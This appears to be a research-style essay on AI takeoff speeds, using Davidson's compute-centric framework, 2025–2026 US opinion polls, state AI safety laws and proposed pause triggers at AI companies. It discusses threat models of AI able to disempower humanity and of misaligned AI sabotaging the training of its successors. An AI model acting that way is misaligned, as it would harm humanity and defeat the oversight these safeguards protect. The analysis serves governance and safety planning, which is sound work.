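In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives several reasons to care about the length of takeoff, and they also apply to the longer period that begins at wake-up. When progress is slow, people have more time to respond between the first clear evidence that AI is dangerous and the point of no return, and more of them are paying attention. Safety researchers also have more time to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Davidson expects this work to be especially valuable because the later systems will be similar in structure and behavior.

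Speed also affects who ends up with power. If progress takes months rather than many years, other companies and countries have less time to catch up, so the leader is more likely to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

Only part of the interval is useful for governance and safety work. Davidson suspects that clear warnings of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) will become possible only after AI could automate 20% of tasks. He also thinks AI could probably disempower humanity before it could automate all of them. The time to act on a clear warning is therefore shorter than takeoff itself, and shorter still if the warning doesn't come as soon as it is possible.

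### What AI can do and what people see

The model's wake-up depends on AI's capabilities, but most people see only what AI has already done. In a blog post that shares its title with his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that the actual use of AI will take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, even if AI is safe, compared with roughly three years for takeoff. Computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. Workers and organisations that AI threatens to replace will try to block it, and people will hesitate to let AI make important decisions.

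These delays would matter less if they slowed everything equally, but Davidson expects them to be short in AI research. A company might keep its best AI for research instead of selling it, to pull further ahead. AI could then improve very quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

AI must spread through the economy before it adds $10 trillion a year, but it can become dangerous without spreading at all. Slow adoption therefore delays the economic gains but not the danger. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson expects the time from AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and "plausibly negative", meaning the dangerous AI could come first.

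An example with invented dates shows how this could happen. Suppose AI could readily automate 6% of tasks in January 2027 and 20% in January 2029, and could disempower humanity in January 2031, a few months before AGI. Suppose also that the economy takes three years to make use of each new ability. If automating each 1% of tasks adds $500 billion a year, AI would add $3 trillion a year in January 2030 and $10 trillion a year in January 2032.

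time left = years between the two capabilities − deployment delay

Investors who respond to what AI could do at the 6% threshold have four years before AI could disempower humanity. Voters who wait until AI has added $3 trillion have one year, and those who wait for $10 trillion are a year too late.

The delay would probably shrink from three years, because better AI may be easier to adopt and AI that surpasses people might persuade regulators to allow it. But this would mostly speed up the last part of the process, so AI's effects might appear suddenly, too late for seeing them to help.

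Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will become able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy, the equivalent of the model's 6% threshold. The $3 trillion doesn't count AI's work in AI research.

Davidson didn't give a higher estimate partly because companies will be trying hard to make money from AI. He also thinks AI would need to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, which is far above 6%. Another reason was that AGI seemed unlikely by 2030, which left AI several years to spread. He has since come to expect AGI sooner, so that reason is now weaker.

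### Recognition ahead of economic impact

However, people can recognize AI's importance long before it shows up in growth figures. They can watch the same demonstrations as investors, and accidents and warnings from researchers can also draw their attention.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. Other researchers backed Coxon. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the risk from current models is low but the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%.

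Similar warnings had attracted much less attention before. When the safety researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, much of the public saw the turmoil there as an internal company matter, according to Fortune (2026). By the time Coxon posted, many Americans already had a grievance against the industry. In February and March 2026, opinion on data centres had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. This suggests that a warning spreads further when people already dislike something about AI, even if their complaint has little to do with extinction.

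Opinion surveys show how far recognition has spread, but few of them allow comparisons over time. Our World in Data notes that most give only a snapshot. The questions that pollsters have repeated give mixed results:

| Question to American adults | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | 50% more concerned (June 2025) | 52% more concerned (June 2026) |
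| Will AI increase or decrease the number of job opportunities, or make little difference? | 56% decrease (April 2025) | 70% decrease (March 2026) |
| How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat (2023) | 36% very or somewhat (late 2024) |

Pew Research Center (2026) asked about daily life and found a change of two points, which could easily be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a 14-point rise on jobs, much too large to be chance. The jobs result is also closer to recognition in the sense that matters here, since people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs expect it to change society.

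Recognition can fade. Concern about extinction fell from 46% in a YouGov survey of 20,810 people to 36% in a smaller YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, even though AI was improving quickly. YouGov (2025) then found that concern had risen again since March of that year. If concern fades in the same way after the alarm of September 2026, public attention may last for a much shorter time than the interval between wake-up and AGI.

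Polls taken just after Coxon's post found widespread worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This is about twice the 36% in the table, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the post. In October, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

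The answer options also affect survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can, as 37% did in Pew's. Still, all five found more Americans with a negative view of AI than a positive one.

People can view AI negatively without expecting AGI. In an October 2025 YouGov poll reported by Android Central (2025), 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. People who believe this may worry about jobs or electricity bills without seeing a need to prepare for AGI.

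The surveys cover only the United States, but they are strong evidence against the idea that the public will notice AI only after it has transformed the economy. By March 2026, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, although AI was adding far less than $10 trillion a year. The economic delay in Davidson's argument is real, but it no longer determines when much of the public recognizes AI's importance.

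### How long laws take

Lawmakers also acted before any large economic effect, and before the alarm of September 2026. Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI:

- California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.
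- New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and the governor signed it in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the yearly independent audits that it requires don't begin until 2028.

California's law therefore took effect 12 months after it was proposed, and New York's will take effect 22 months after. But the same California senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from that bill, California also took almost two years.

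If the interval between wake-up and AGI is a little over four years, as in a typical run of the model, there is time for one such law and perhaps a second that corrects its faults. If the interval is two or three years, as in the 2025 update, a law that moves at New York's pace would take up most of that time. In the invented example, voters who wait until AI has added $3 trillion have one year before AI is able to disempower humanity, which is about how long a law as fast as SB 53 would need to take effect.

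These laws are also fairly modest. They mostly give the public and regulators more information, and none requires a developer to get permission before training a more capable model. Stricter rules would probably meet more resistance and take longer, as SB 1047 did.

### Preparing for the window, and whether to raise the alarm

The 2025 update puts the policy window at one to five years. During this time AI would plainly be the most important thing happening in the world, but people could still influence the outcome. The update advises people who worry about AI risk to prepare before the window opens. For example, they could draft laws on AI systems that make biological or nuclear weapons much easier to build, and plan how a government AI project should work in case a government starts one.

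The dates of the state laws support this advice and also show its limits. A finished draft saves time before a bill is introduced, but it doesn't shorten the year between signature and effect in New York or the year and a half before the first audits in Illinois. To shorten those delays, someone would need to train auditors and set up an office before the law required them.

The author warns against desperate measures, because the window will probably last several years and its length is uncertain. A drastic step might make sense if AGI were months away, but might do harm if AGI turned out to be five years away. This uncertainty is also a reason to keep some plans in case AGI arrives much later.

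People concerned about AI risk disagree about whether they should try to make society wake up to AI sooner. Some have long feared that talk of imminent AGI would attract more companies to the race to build it. The author replies that the industry is already so focused on AGI that warnings are unlikely to speed it up much, and that helping society prepare now matters more. The update also suggests following Anthropic, which had begun to say that AGI would come soon instead of stressing how uncertain the date was. The author accepts that there may be other good reasons not to focus on public awareness.

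This reply is convincing about AI companies but less so about governments, which are among Davidson's key actors. A president who becomes convinced that AGI is near might regulate it or fund a crash programme to build it before a rival does.

Ordinary voters seem less likely to speed up the race. The 64% who think AI is developing too fast are one sign of this, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Whether raising awareness is dangerous may therefore depend mostly on who hears the warning and whether it stresses the risks of AGI or the advantage of having it first.

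### Recognition without a response

Even widespread recognition may not lead to action. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all respondents, didn't name AI as a top issue.

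This survey came before Coxon's post, so the 6% may have risen. Politicians can also act on an issue that few voters rank highly, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 about a month after the survey. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But support is easy to express in a survey, and it may not last when companies lobby against a bill or the parties divide over it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

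### Warning signs inside AI companies

Davidson has also proposed safeguards that don't depend on public recognition. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson argued that AI companies should watch for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Outsiders would find this hard to see, because companies can roughly estimate how many chips a rival has but can't easily tell how fast its algorithms are improving.

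He suggested that a company should pause if it saw either of two warning signs without having protective measures in place:

- AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that the company makes three years' worth of progress, at the average rate of 2020 to 2023, in less than 18 months. Surveys of staff and randomised trials would help to show that AI was the cause.
- AI can complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. This would catch a sudden jump, in which a new model can do most of the research before the company has measured any acceleration.

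If the signs were ambiguous, the company would give the new model to a small fraction of its staff and measure how much more they got done.

The protective measures would include security that could keep out state-backed hackers, since anyone who stole the model could advance quickly without any safeguards. The company would also need to make sure a misaligned AI couldn't sabotage the training of its successors. It would commit to using much of its AI labour to reduce risks, and state in advance how fast it could safely proceed.

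Davidson also wanted a trusted outside body, such as a government agency, to approve the most important decisions. This would reassure each company that its rivals weren't secretly racing ahead. He thought no private company should decide by itself whether the world moves to superintelligence in one year or ten.

The first sign may already have appeared. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is close to Davidson's threshold. The two measures differ, because METR looked at overall capabilities and used a later baseline. But if Davidson's proposal is sound, they are similar enough that the protective measures should be ready now.

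The proposal's weak point is that companies would have to keep a promise to pause when pausing was most expensive. Few Americans would trust such a promise. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Outside approval would make the promise more credible, but governments would have to set up a body to grant it, which could take as long as the state laws did.
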